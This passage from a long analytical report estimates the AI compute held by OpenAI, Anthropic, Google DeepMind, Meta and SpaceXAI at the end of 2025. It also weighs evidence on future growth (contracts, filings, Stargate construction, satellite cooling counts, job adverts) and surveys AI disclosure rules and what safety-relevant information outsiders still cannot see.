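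The methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending estimate was 506,000 and the power estimate was 384,000. OpenAI's capacity therefore grew about 3.2-fold in 2025 by the spending method and 4.5-fold by the power method. For measuring how fast developers are growing, that difference matters more than the close match in 2025.

Nvidia's annual report provides a weaker check. In it, Nvidia told shareholders that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting from cloud companies. OpenAI describes itself in those words. This confirms that OpenAI was a very large user of Nvidia chips, but Nvidia gave no number.

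### Anthropic's conflicting figures

Anthropic's capacity is harder to estimate because the main figure comes from a competitor. OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year.

OpenAI had a reason to make its lead look large to investors, so the memo's figure of 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic may be too low. If so, the gap between Anthropic's power and its spending was even wider.

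Epoch AI suggests several explanations. Anthropic's spending may have risen late in the year, its chips may have been cheaper or less efficient, or the two figures may count different things. The prospectus now allows a test of the first explanation. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 was $1.1 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 compute plans are ‘highly uncertain’, analyst says*, and it spent about twice that on compute and infrastructure, according to Zinner. That is about $2.2 billion, which leaves $4.6 billion of the year's $6.8 billion for the second half. If spending grew at a steady percentage rate, it had reached an annual rate of about $13 billion by the end of December.

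| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, end of 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.4 gigawatts | 74% |
| H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 68% |
| Cloud spending in 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion | 42% |
| Year-end spending rate, from annual totals | $24.5 billion | $10.8 billion | 44% |
| Year-end rate, using Anthropic's half-year figures | $24.5 billion | $13.0 billion | 53% |

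Late growth therefore explains part of the gap. Cheaper chips could explain the rest. At these rates, Anthropic would have paid about $1.25 an hour for each H100-equivalent, 22% less than the roughly $1.60 OpenAI would have paid. That discount is believable, since Anthropic rents many chips designed by Amazon and Google. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that one of Google's recent chips costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed. But OpenAI's spending may also have risen late in the year, in which case Anthropic's discount would have to be larger.

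Differences in accounting probably matter less. Epoch AI took some of its data on Anthropic's 2025 spending from projections dated December 2025, but the prospectus implies a total only slightly higher.

### Counting Amazon's chips

Epoch AI can check part of Anthropic's total against the data centres Amazon built for it. The largest is a campus in Indiana, part of Project Rainier. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s and drawing just over 600 megawatts. Amazon also has a site in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100-equivalents, which at least one analyst says is for Anthropic. Together, the two sites suggest that Anthropic had between 500,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium.

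The model assumes that Trainium2 made up about 52% of Anthropic's power, with Nvidia and Google chips making up the rest. The average is then

0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977 ≈ 861 H100-equivalents per megawatt

and 1,400 megawatts gives about 1.21 million, close to the full model's 1.19 million. About 550,000 of that is Trainium, which fits the sites. The exact mix matters surprisingly little. Raising Trainium's share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

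Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips. The model implies about 820,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus alone added the equivalent of roughly 300,000 more in the first half of 2026, so the model's figure is consistent with Anthropic's.

This check covers only about half of Anthropic's fleet. Nobody has counted its Nvidia and Google chips in the same way, so the estimate for the other half still depends on OpenAI's memo. The 90% range for the total is 842,000 to 1.72 million.

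22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, added up Anthropic's deals and estimated that it had 2 gigawatts of capacity at the beginning of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic was paying. Its spending rate of $13 billion a year would come to $6.5 billion per gigawatt, well below the $8.5 billion a year that Epoch AI estimates a large cloud company pays to own and run a typical site. At 1.4 gigawatts, the same spending comes to $9.3 billion per gigawatt, which is much more plausible. Adding up deals can count capacity before it is running, and 22V Research acknowledges that its timing may be imprecise.

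### Developers inside larger companies

Outsiders have good estimates of how many chips Google and Meta own, because suppliers' accounts contain evidence of chip sales. They know much less about how many of those chips are running and how many the companies' AI divisions can use.

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, three-quarters of them its own TPUs. Chip companies usually record a sale on delivery, but the customer then has to install the chips. CoreWeave once said installation took about three months, and later said it took weeks. Overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations for months in early 2025. Google was buying so quickly that, with a typical installation delay, only about 69% of its computing capacity, or 3.42 million H100-equivalents, would have been running at the end of 2025.

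Epoch AI then splits the running chips between the cloud business, which used about half, and everything else. It guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and that DeepMind used 57% of the other half:

0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

That gives DeepMind 1.58 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.01 million to 2.55 million. The range is wide because the two percentages are mostly guesswork.

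Alphabet's accounts show that it spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category that consists mainly of shared AI research, close to OpenAI's $19 billion of R&D. DeepMind also pays less for each chip, so its research fleet could well have been as large as OpenAI's. SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40% of all Google's compute went to DeepMind's training. If half of the total went to the cloud business, only 10% would be left for consumer Gemini, search, advertising and everything else, so at least one of those figures is probably wrong or defined differently.

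For Meta, Epoch AI starts with 2.31 million H100-equivalents, estimates that 1.72 million were running, and assigns about half of those to Meta Superintelligence Labs. That share could still be consistent with Meta's statement in early 2025 that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business, because the core business also buys things unrelated to AI. If 70% of the spending was on AI and the core business took 51% of the total, the systems that choose ads and posts might have received only 21% of the total, and frontier AI could have received the other 49%.

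Meta had also signed contracts to rent capacity, including one with CoreWeave worth $14.2 billion. CoreWeave's accounts for early 2026 show that two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 45% and 20% of its $2 billion in quarterly revenue, and that no other customer provided more than 10%. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most $800 million a year, about a third of what the contract will eventually require. Epoch AI adds only about 91,000 H100-equivalents for all of Meta's rented compute, which brings the total for Meta's AI division to roughly 1 million.

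The estimate for SpaceXAI is the most certain of the five because SpaceX has published chip counts for its Colossus data centres. Colossus 1 had about 276,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the first phase of Colossus 2 had 278,000. Adding 61,000 for other sites and rented capacity gives 615,000, the figure Epoch AI reported when it launched the estimates. Epoch's documentation gives 635,000, with a one-in-three chance that some of the next phase was already running.

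SpaceXAI's compute became harder to estimate in 2026, when SpaceX started renting chips to competitors. Epoch AI estimated that the two Colossus sites had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, but only about 1.1 million were available to SpaceXAI after Anthropic took over Colossus 1. Google agreed to rent about 280,000 more from October. Anyone adding up compute across developers has to subtract these chips from SpaceXAI's total when counting them for Anthropic or Google, to avoid counting them twice.

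### Models on other companies' clouds

When a cloud company sells access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, it isn't obvious which company's compute total should include the chips that run them. Epoch AI attributes compute to the company that pays for it, so Anthropic's total includes the chips that serve Claude on other companies' clouds, but OpenAI's leaves out the chips on which Microsoft served OpenAI's models.

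Epoch AI thinks Microsoft's chips could add up to about 25% to OpenAI's capacity. Including them would raise OpenAI's total to about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, and Anthropic's capacity would then be 55% of OpenAI's instead of 68%.

Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's compute from financial figures. In 2025, Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million as their share of sales made through them, reportedly about half of its gross margin on those sales. Epoch AI infers that the sales were worth roughly $1 billion and used about 10% of Anthropic's total compute. Both estimates may be too low. If the gross margin was 40%, as reported for the whole company in 2025, the partners' half was 20% of sales, and the sales were worth $1.8 billion. They would then account for 40% of Anthropic's revenue, close to the share it earned through cloud marketplaces in 2026, and perhaps 16% of its compute.

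After a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI no longer receives a share of Microsoft's revenue from these sales, which makes it harder to argue that the chips are OpenAI's compute in any sense.

### Shares of the world's compute

By the end of 2025, the industry had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. If chips take three months to install, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running by then, or about 12 million if installation takes six months.

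| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 4% | 5% |
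| All five | 6.15 million | | 38% | 51% |

The last column is somewhat too high, because a longer installation time would also reduce the number of chips running at Google and Meta. Epoch AI concludes that the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Their ranking is less certain. DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI, but Anthropic almost certainly had less.

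The industry is growing so fast that these estimates are already dated. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Juniewicz and You (2026) report that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom alone shipped TPUs with the computing power of about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than OpenAI's whole fleet had nine months earlier.

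Anthropic has probably been catching up with OpenAI in compute spending. In You's analysis, Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. If OpenAI's spending grew steadily and came to the $50 billion it planned for 2026, its rate in the middle of that quarter was about $55 billion a year. Anthropic's spending would then have been nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's.

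Spending has become a worse guide to capacity because prices now vary more. Google's deal with SpaceX costs $920 million a month, or about $4.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent. That hourly rate is almost three times what OpenAI seems to have paid in 2025. About half of Anthropic's third-quarter bill was for short-term compute. If all its compute had cost $1.25 an hour per H100-equivalent, Anthropic would have had 3.6 million H100-equivalents. If the short-term compute had instead cost Google's hourly rate, it would have had 2.3 million.

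### Capacity and use

Even a perfect count of chips would not show how well a developer uses them. Epoch AI counts a rented chip as used if it is available, even when it is idle. H100-equivalents also measure only rated speed on 8-bit numbers, which is a poor guide to how many customers a chip can serve. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew almost twice as fast as its 8-bit computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold.

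Outsiders also cannot tell from a developer's total compute how much goes to research, safety or customers, so that information has to come from the developer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how compute is allocated, includes a first snapshot from the company, and describes a plan for outside evaluators to monitor such figures.

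The size of an unreleased model's training run is especially hard to infer. If OpenAI's chips achieved 25% of their rated 16-bit speed, its fleet at the end of 2025 could have repeated GPT-4's training in about 14 hours. At the same speed, a tenth of the fleet could have performed 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and half of it could have performed 1.7 × 10²⁷. The same estimate of total capacity is consistent with either run, or with no large run at all.

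The size of a particular cluster is a limited guide to the size of a developer's training runs. In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said it would use it to train frontier models. The largest training run Meta disclosed the following year used 32,000 H100s, for a model it never released.

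## What filings, announcements and job adverts say about future growth

The number of chips a developer has today is little help in judging how many it will have in two years. Outsiders have to estimate that from contracts, building sites, interviews and job adverts, some of which are much stronger evidence than others. One way to rank them is by how much the developer would lose if its plans turned out to be wrong. Anthropic would owe Amazon billions of dollars if it had ordered too much computing capacity, while OpenAI can leave a job advert online for three years at almost no cost.

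The Texas power grid shows why the cost of requesting a connection matters. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that by April 2026, companies had asked to connect large users totalling more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand. Most of the requests were for data centres. Speculative requests slowed after a new law made applicants prove that they controlled a site and pay at least $100,000 for a study.

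The table ranks nine kinds of evidence, with the costliest to get wrong at the top.

| Evidence | Example | Cost of being wrong | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cancellable contract | Anthropic's minimum of $110 billion with Amazon | Paying for unused capacity | A floor on future spending |
| Audited filing | Anthropic's share prospectus | Lawsuits and penalties | Past spending and signed commitments |
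| Supplier's filing or order book | TeraWulf's 20-year lease to Anthropic | Mostly the supplier's money | The size, place and date of new capacity |
| Permits and construction | The Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas | Money already spent on the site | The earliest realistic opening date |
| Investor presentation | OpenAI's $856 billion spending plan | Investors' trust, and possible lawsuits | Management's current targets |
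| Leaked memo | An OpenAI executive's claim of a compute advantage | Embarrassment | What managers tell their staff |
| Press announcement | About 7 gigawatts of Stargate capacity | Some bad publicity | Intentions and partners |
| Interview | Amodei's account of how Anthropic orders compute | Very little | The reasoning behind a plan |
| Job advert | 749 open roles at OpenAI | Almost nothing | Which teams want to hire |

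Even a signed contract can fall through if the supplier doesn't deliver. Anthropic might be able to cancel a $45 billion contract with Nscale if Nscale can't finance its West Virginia site or misses its deadlines, according to iNews24's *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. In August, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). By October, SB Energy had postponed its stock market listing, which could make it harder to pay for construction.

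Audited accounts are reliable about the past but cover the future only in their lists of commitments. OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which became public through a journalist, record $34 billion of costs, about half of it paid to Microsoft. These figures show how much OpenAI depended on one supplier that year, but they don't show what it will buy in 2027. A prospectus reveals more about future plans, though it can change quickly. Anthropic warned on the cover of the first version of its prospectus that the information "is not complete and may be changed", and a week later it raised its estimate for future Google chips by $25 billion.

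Suppliers often disclose a developer's plans before the developer does. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* counted 999 filings in which other organisations named Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, 2026, when Anthropic had published none of its own. One was from TeraWulf, a data-centre company that had leased Anthropic about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, for delivery in late 2027 and early 2028. The biggest deals were harder to find. Google included its Anthropic contract in a total of hundreds of billions of dollars without naming the company. Broadcom told regulators that it had guaranteed $29 billion of debt for "a customer", then named Anthropic in a press release, so readers needed both documents to learn who the chips were for.

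Executives have fewer legal worries when writing to staff than in filings, and more reason to be encouraging. In early 2026, OpenAI's Denise Dresser told employees in a memo that the company had "a real structural advantage" in compute, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by Cleanview, which tracks energy and data-centre projects. OpenAI did have more capacity than Anthropic at the time. But Cleanview found that Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic passed 1 gigawatt in March, when OpenAI's largest Stargate site had about a fifth as much. The memo was therefore better evidence of how much capacity OpenAI had ordered than of how soon that capacity would arrive.

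### Stargate, from announcement to working capacity

Stargate is a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank to build data centres for OpenAI. In September 2025, the partners announced five new sites, which brought Stargate's planned capacity to about 7 gigawatts and the investment to more than $400 billion, according to Converge Digest. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found that construction or land clearing was under way at seven American sites by April 2026, with more than 9 gigawatts planned in total.

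Only the site in Abilene, Texas, has working capacity so far. The table gives total power, including cooling, and combines Epoch AI's estimates with dates from companies, permits and other analysts.

| Site | Planned gigawatts | Working gigawatts | Companies' or permit date | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | 0.9 in September, perhaps 1.2 by November | Third and fourth buildings finished by March 2026 | All eight buildings working by November 2026 |
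| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | 0 | First building handed over in late 2026 | First building working in August 2027, all ten in November 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | 0 | Delivery in the first half of 2027 | Complete in late 2028, or first power in 2029 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | 0 | Up to 1.5 gigawatts by 2027, together with Lordstown | Complete at the end of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | 0 | Second half of 2027 | Complete in late 2028 |
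| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | 0 | | Complete in late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | 0 | See Milam County | Unknown |

Between 9% and 12% of the planned capacity is therefore working, depending on whether Abilene's last two buildings are running. None of the other sites was due to be working by now, so this share is not in itself a failure. Abilene is already a large addition for OpenAI. The six buildings added there in 2026 would hold about 764,000 H100-equivalents, equal to 44% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

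Abilene also shows how easily outsiders can count capacity too early. In April, Epoch AI reported that four buildings, or 0.6 gigawatts, were working, because they looked finished in satellite images. Oracle then posted that only 200 megawatts of computing equipment was operational, which meant two buildings. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction, which halved the estimate. Epoch AI now estimates that the third and fourth buildings opened in late May, but Cleanview cites a June press release from the site's builder, Crusoe, as evidence that they still weren't online. On September 10, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings with 618 megawatts of computing equipment.

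The November date for the last two buildings is less well supported. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* notes that the eighth building looked about as complete in March as the third had in September, and assumes that the eighth would also need seven more months. But if the third building opened in late May, it took eight months from that stage, which moves the eighth building's opening to the second half of November. Oracle gave no date for either building.

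Announced capacity can also go to another company. In March, OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft took 900 megawatts next door. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* cites reports of trouble with financing and power, along with changes in OpenAI's demand forecasts. Counting the expansion towards OpenAI's growth would have been wrong, even though a data centre is still being built.

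Public records contradict what Oracle told investors about its New Mexico site. Oracle originally planned to run the site's own power plant on two sets of gas turbines, each permitted to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which much stricter rules apply. State officials found that the two sets could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. Oracle withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which still needed a new gas pipeline. The state had refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators began a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis therefore moved their forecast for first power to 2029. On June 10, Oracle still told investors that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027. According to iNews24, Oracle warned its partners in September that power might be late, but kept the schedule.

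Oracle may still find another source of power. But the pipeline's route depends on regulators, and Oracle can't speed up their decisions by promising a date, so the permit records deserve more weight than that date.

Official ceremonies are also a poor guide to when construction starts. Obando (2026), in *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*, reported the start of work in Michigan in June, but satellite images had shown foundation work there in March.

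### From fans and substations to gigawatts

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building reveals roughly how much power the chips inside can draw. Analysts identify the type of equipment in a satellite image, count the units, and measure their fans. Epoch AI's *Methodology* then uses the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove:

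Power for computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for the additional heat from lights and power supplies. To get the site's total power, Epoch AI multiplies the result by 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and by 1.4 for most others.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model puts their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to 211.7 megawatts, so the model was off by less than 1%. With an assumed overhead of 1.1, the building could support about 191 megawatts of computing equipment and would draw about 230 megawatts in total.

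Most estimates are less accurate. Epoch AI expects its figures for computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so if it estimates 200 megawatts, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 143 to 280. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and the model gave an impossible 1.5 gigawatts.

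Power connections provide a check on estimates of a site's capacity, because a site can't use more electricity than its substations and generators supply. Air-quality permits list the number and size of backup generators, which developers often design to cover the whole site. Epoch AI compared six power estimates for the Abilene site, based on cooling, chips, substations, gas turbines and company statements. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147, or about 1.2 gigawatts for all eight buildings.

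A missing power connection can also delay a site that otherwise looks ready. The builders of an Oracle data center in Wisconsin may miss their 2027 date because regulators haven't approved the power infrastructure, according to ServerNews' *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* (2026). OpenAI's planned $20 billion site in Georgia ran into a problem with the utility before construction began, Skibell (2026) reported in *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*.

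Epoch AI uses whatever evidence is available to estimate when a building will open. Texas filings give February 15, 2027 as the completion date for the first building in Shackelford County. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months for installing and testing equipment, which puts the opening in August 2027. The developer's date of late 2026 is for handing over the building, at least seven months before the estimated start of computing. When the only evidence is a finished roof, Epoch AI normally allows 150 days, or longer if the cooling or power equipment is missing.

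Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* uses the timelines of other sites to estimate when the Milam County site will reach 1 gigawatt. Those sites typically took two to two and a half years from land clearing to reach that capacity, which points to about January 2028 for Milam. Epoch AI chose the end of 2028 instead because delays are more likely than early finishes. The extra year is a judgment, and it is longer than many of the delays analysts are trying to detect.

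Satellite tracking also misses a lot. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The database may overlook sites under 100 megawatts. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that the two companies are now looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts while they wait for larger ones. Forty such sites would total about a gigawatt. Even when analysts find a building, they may not know which developer rents it.

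### How much to discount an announcement

Studies of data-centre delays disagree mostly because they count different projects. Latitude Media reported that the research firm Sightline Climate found 26% of 110 projects due in 2025 were late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports Sightline's warning that up to half of the capacity planned for 2026 could be delayed, because as much as 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction.

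Knuhtsen and colleagues object that most of those projects were never likely to open in 2026. Over six months, their forecast for North American data centres at the end of the year changed by only about 1% for sites that large cloud companies were building themselves, and by less than 5% for sites those companies would rent. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast, so few outsiders can check it. But the objection is sound, because a project with land, equipment on order, a signed grid connection and construction under way is much more likely to open on time than one that has only been announced.

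Plans can also change for political reasons, which satellite images don't show. In November, Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported that OpenAI was discussing lower or different expectations for its 2027 capacity after candidates who favoured restrictions on data centres won American elections.

### Job adverts

Job adverts are cheap to post, but they can appear long before other evidence. A developer that wants to run its own data centres needs people to negotiate for land and power before it can apply for a permit. If Larch, the invented developer, suddenly advertised for 40 power engineers, outsiders could reasonably suspect that it planned to stop renting all its capacity. Adverts for salespeople suggest that management expects to have more to sell, and adverts for chip designers suggest a project that may take years.

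Public research on developers' adverts is thin, and turning a count such as FirstIn's 749 open roles at OpenAI into a growth rate takes two numbers that outsiders don't have:

Hires per year = open roles × 12 ÷ months needed to fill each role

The 749 open roles imply about 3,000 hires a year if each takes three months to fill, or about 1,500 if each takes six. Some hires will replace people who leave. A company of 5,000 that loses 15% of its staff each year needs 750 hires just to keep its headcount steady, so the same adverts could mean growth of 45% or 15%. Some adverts, such as those OpenAI has left open for years, probably exist only to collect applications.

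Counts of job adverts by function are an especially misleading guide to growth in safety teams. Ten new adverts for safety researchers could mean that a developer is expanding the team or replacing ten people who quit. Many safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, for example. AI agents that take over research work further weaken the link between adverts and growth.

### What laws and voluntary agreements require

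Most disclosure rules for AI concern the safety of particular models. The table shows what they reveal about a developer's plans.

| Rule | What the developer discloses | Who receives it | Plans or past conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ operations in training | European Commission | Plans for a training run |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework | The public | Plans for safeguards |
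| California's SB 53 | A report with each new frontier model | The public | Past tests and safeguards |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | State emergency office | Mostly recent conduct |
| American executive order of June 2026, voluntary | A model, up to 30 days before release | Federal government | Plans for a release |
| White House accord, voluntary | A timetable for safety controls | The public | Plans for safeguards |

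The EU AI Act comes closest to revealing a training run in advance. A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will. The Commission's guidelines ask developers to estimate the total before they start the main pretraining run, so officials may hear about a model months before customers do. The public sees only a list of models that have passed the threshold. The threshold is very low for a frontier developer. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, running at 25% of its rated 16-bit speed, could have reached it in about six and a half hours. A notice therefore doesn't distinguish an ordinary model from one trained with a hundred times as much compute, although the Commission can ask for the developer's figures on operations, training time and energy.

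SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must send the state a summary of risks from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries could warn officials about a powerful model before its release, but the law keeps them out of public records. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Judged by how much a developer would lose if it were wrong, its signed contract with Amazon is much stronger evidence than its compliance with SB 53.

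The June executive order requires less of developers than either law. PPC Land (2026) reported that the order lets developers submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before release. Developers have finished most of the training by then, so the government learns when a product is coming but little about their capacity for the next year.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House accord in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that they set deadlines for it on December 3. By December 31, each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee review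 its compliance. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models don't get into computer systems "in unexpected ways".

These auditors will monitor model safety, but not whether a developer can pay for its data centres or how it divides its chips. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for auditors to finish. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the arrangement as companies policing themselves. An auditor could still learn a great deal about internal use, but the public will benefit only if the company or the auditor publishes the results.

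Companies disclose far more about their growth under securities law, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. Outsiders would still be guessing at most of Anthropic's contracts without its share sale. But the law only requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so a company can describe a $110 billion cloud contract in detail and leave out how many chips its safety researchers get.

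### What outsiders still can't see

Someone worried about safety would most want to know the following, none of which a contract or a satellite image reveals:

| Missing information | Closest public evidence | Why it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for safety research | Anthropic's first snapshot of how it allocates compute | To check whether safety keeps pace with growth |
| Internal deployment | OpenAI researchers' rising use of coding agents | To learn which unreleased models already do research, and with what access |
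| Timing and size of the next large run | Anthropic's plan to start pretraining in January 2027 | To finish tests and safeguards before the model exists |
| Tests dropped for lack of time | Developers' reports on released models | To tell faster testing from weaker testing |

Anthropic revealed the timing of its next run only because it announced a delay. It still hasn't said how large the run will be.

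Developers have several reasons to keep their growth plans secret. Rivals could work out which methods are succeeding from how a developer divides its compute. A cloud supplier could use the information to compete with the developer, as Anthropic fears, or charge more if it knew the developer urgently needed chips. Thieves could learn when a valuable model will be finished.

Most of these objections are to publishing details immediately. A developer could publish the number of chip-hours it used for safety work a quarter late, and rivals would learn very little about its next model. It could tell a regulator the date and size of an upcoming training run in confidence. Suppliers already know what the developer has ordered from them, so hiding the total from the public protects less than it seems to.

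Companies also worry that investors will sue if a forecast turns out to be wrong. American law protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with suitable warnings, but not forecasts made in an initial public offering. Anthropic therefore had more reason to be cautious before its listing in November than it has now.

The objection that disclosure could encourage racing is harder to answer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know one another's capabilities can take more risks than teams that know nothing about capabilities. Publishing the date of a large training run could prompt a rival to hurry its own. A confidential report to a regulator avoids that problem, but the public then has to trust the regulator to understand the report and act on it. Publishing figures for safety compute carries much less of this risk, because a rival could use them to judge how careful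 the developer is but not how close it is to winning.
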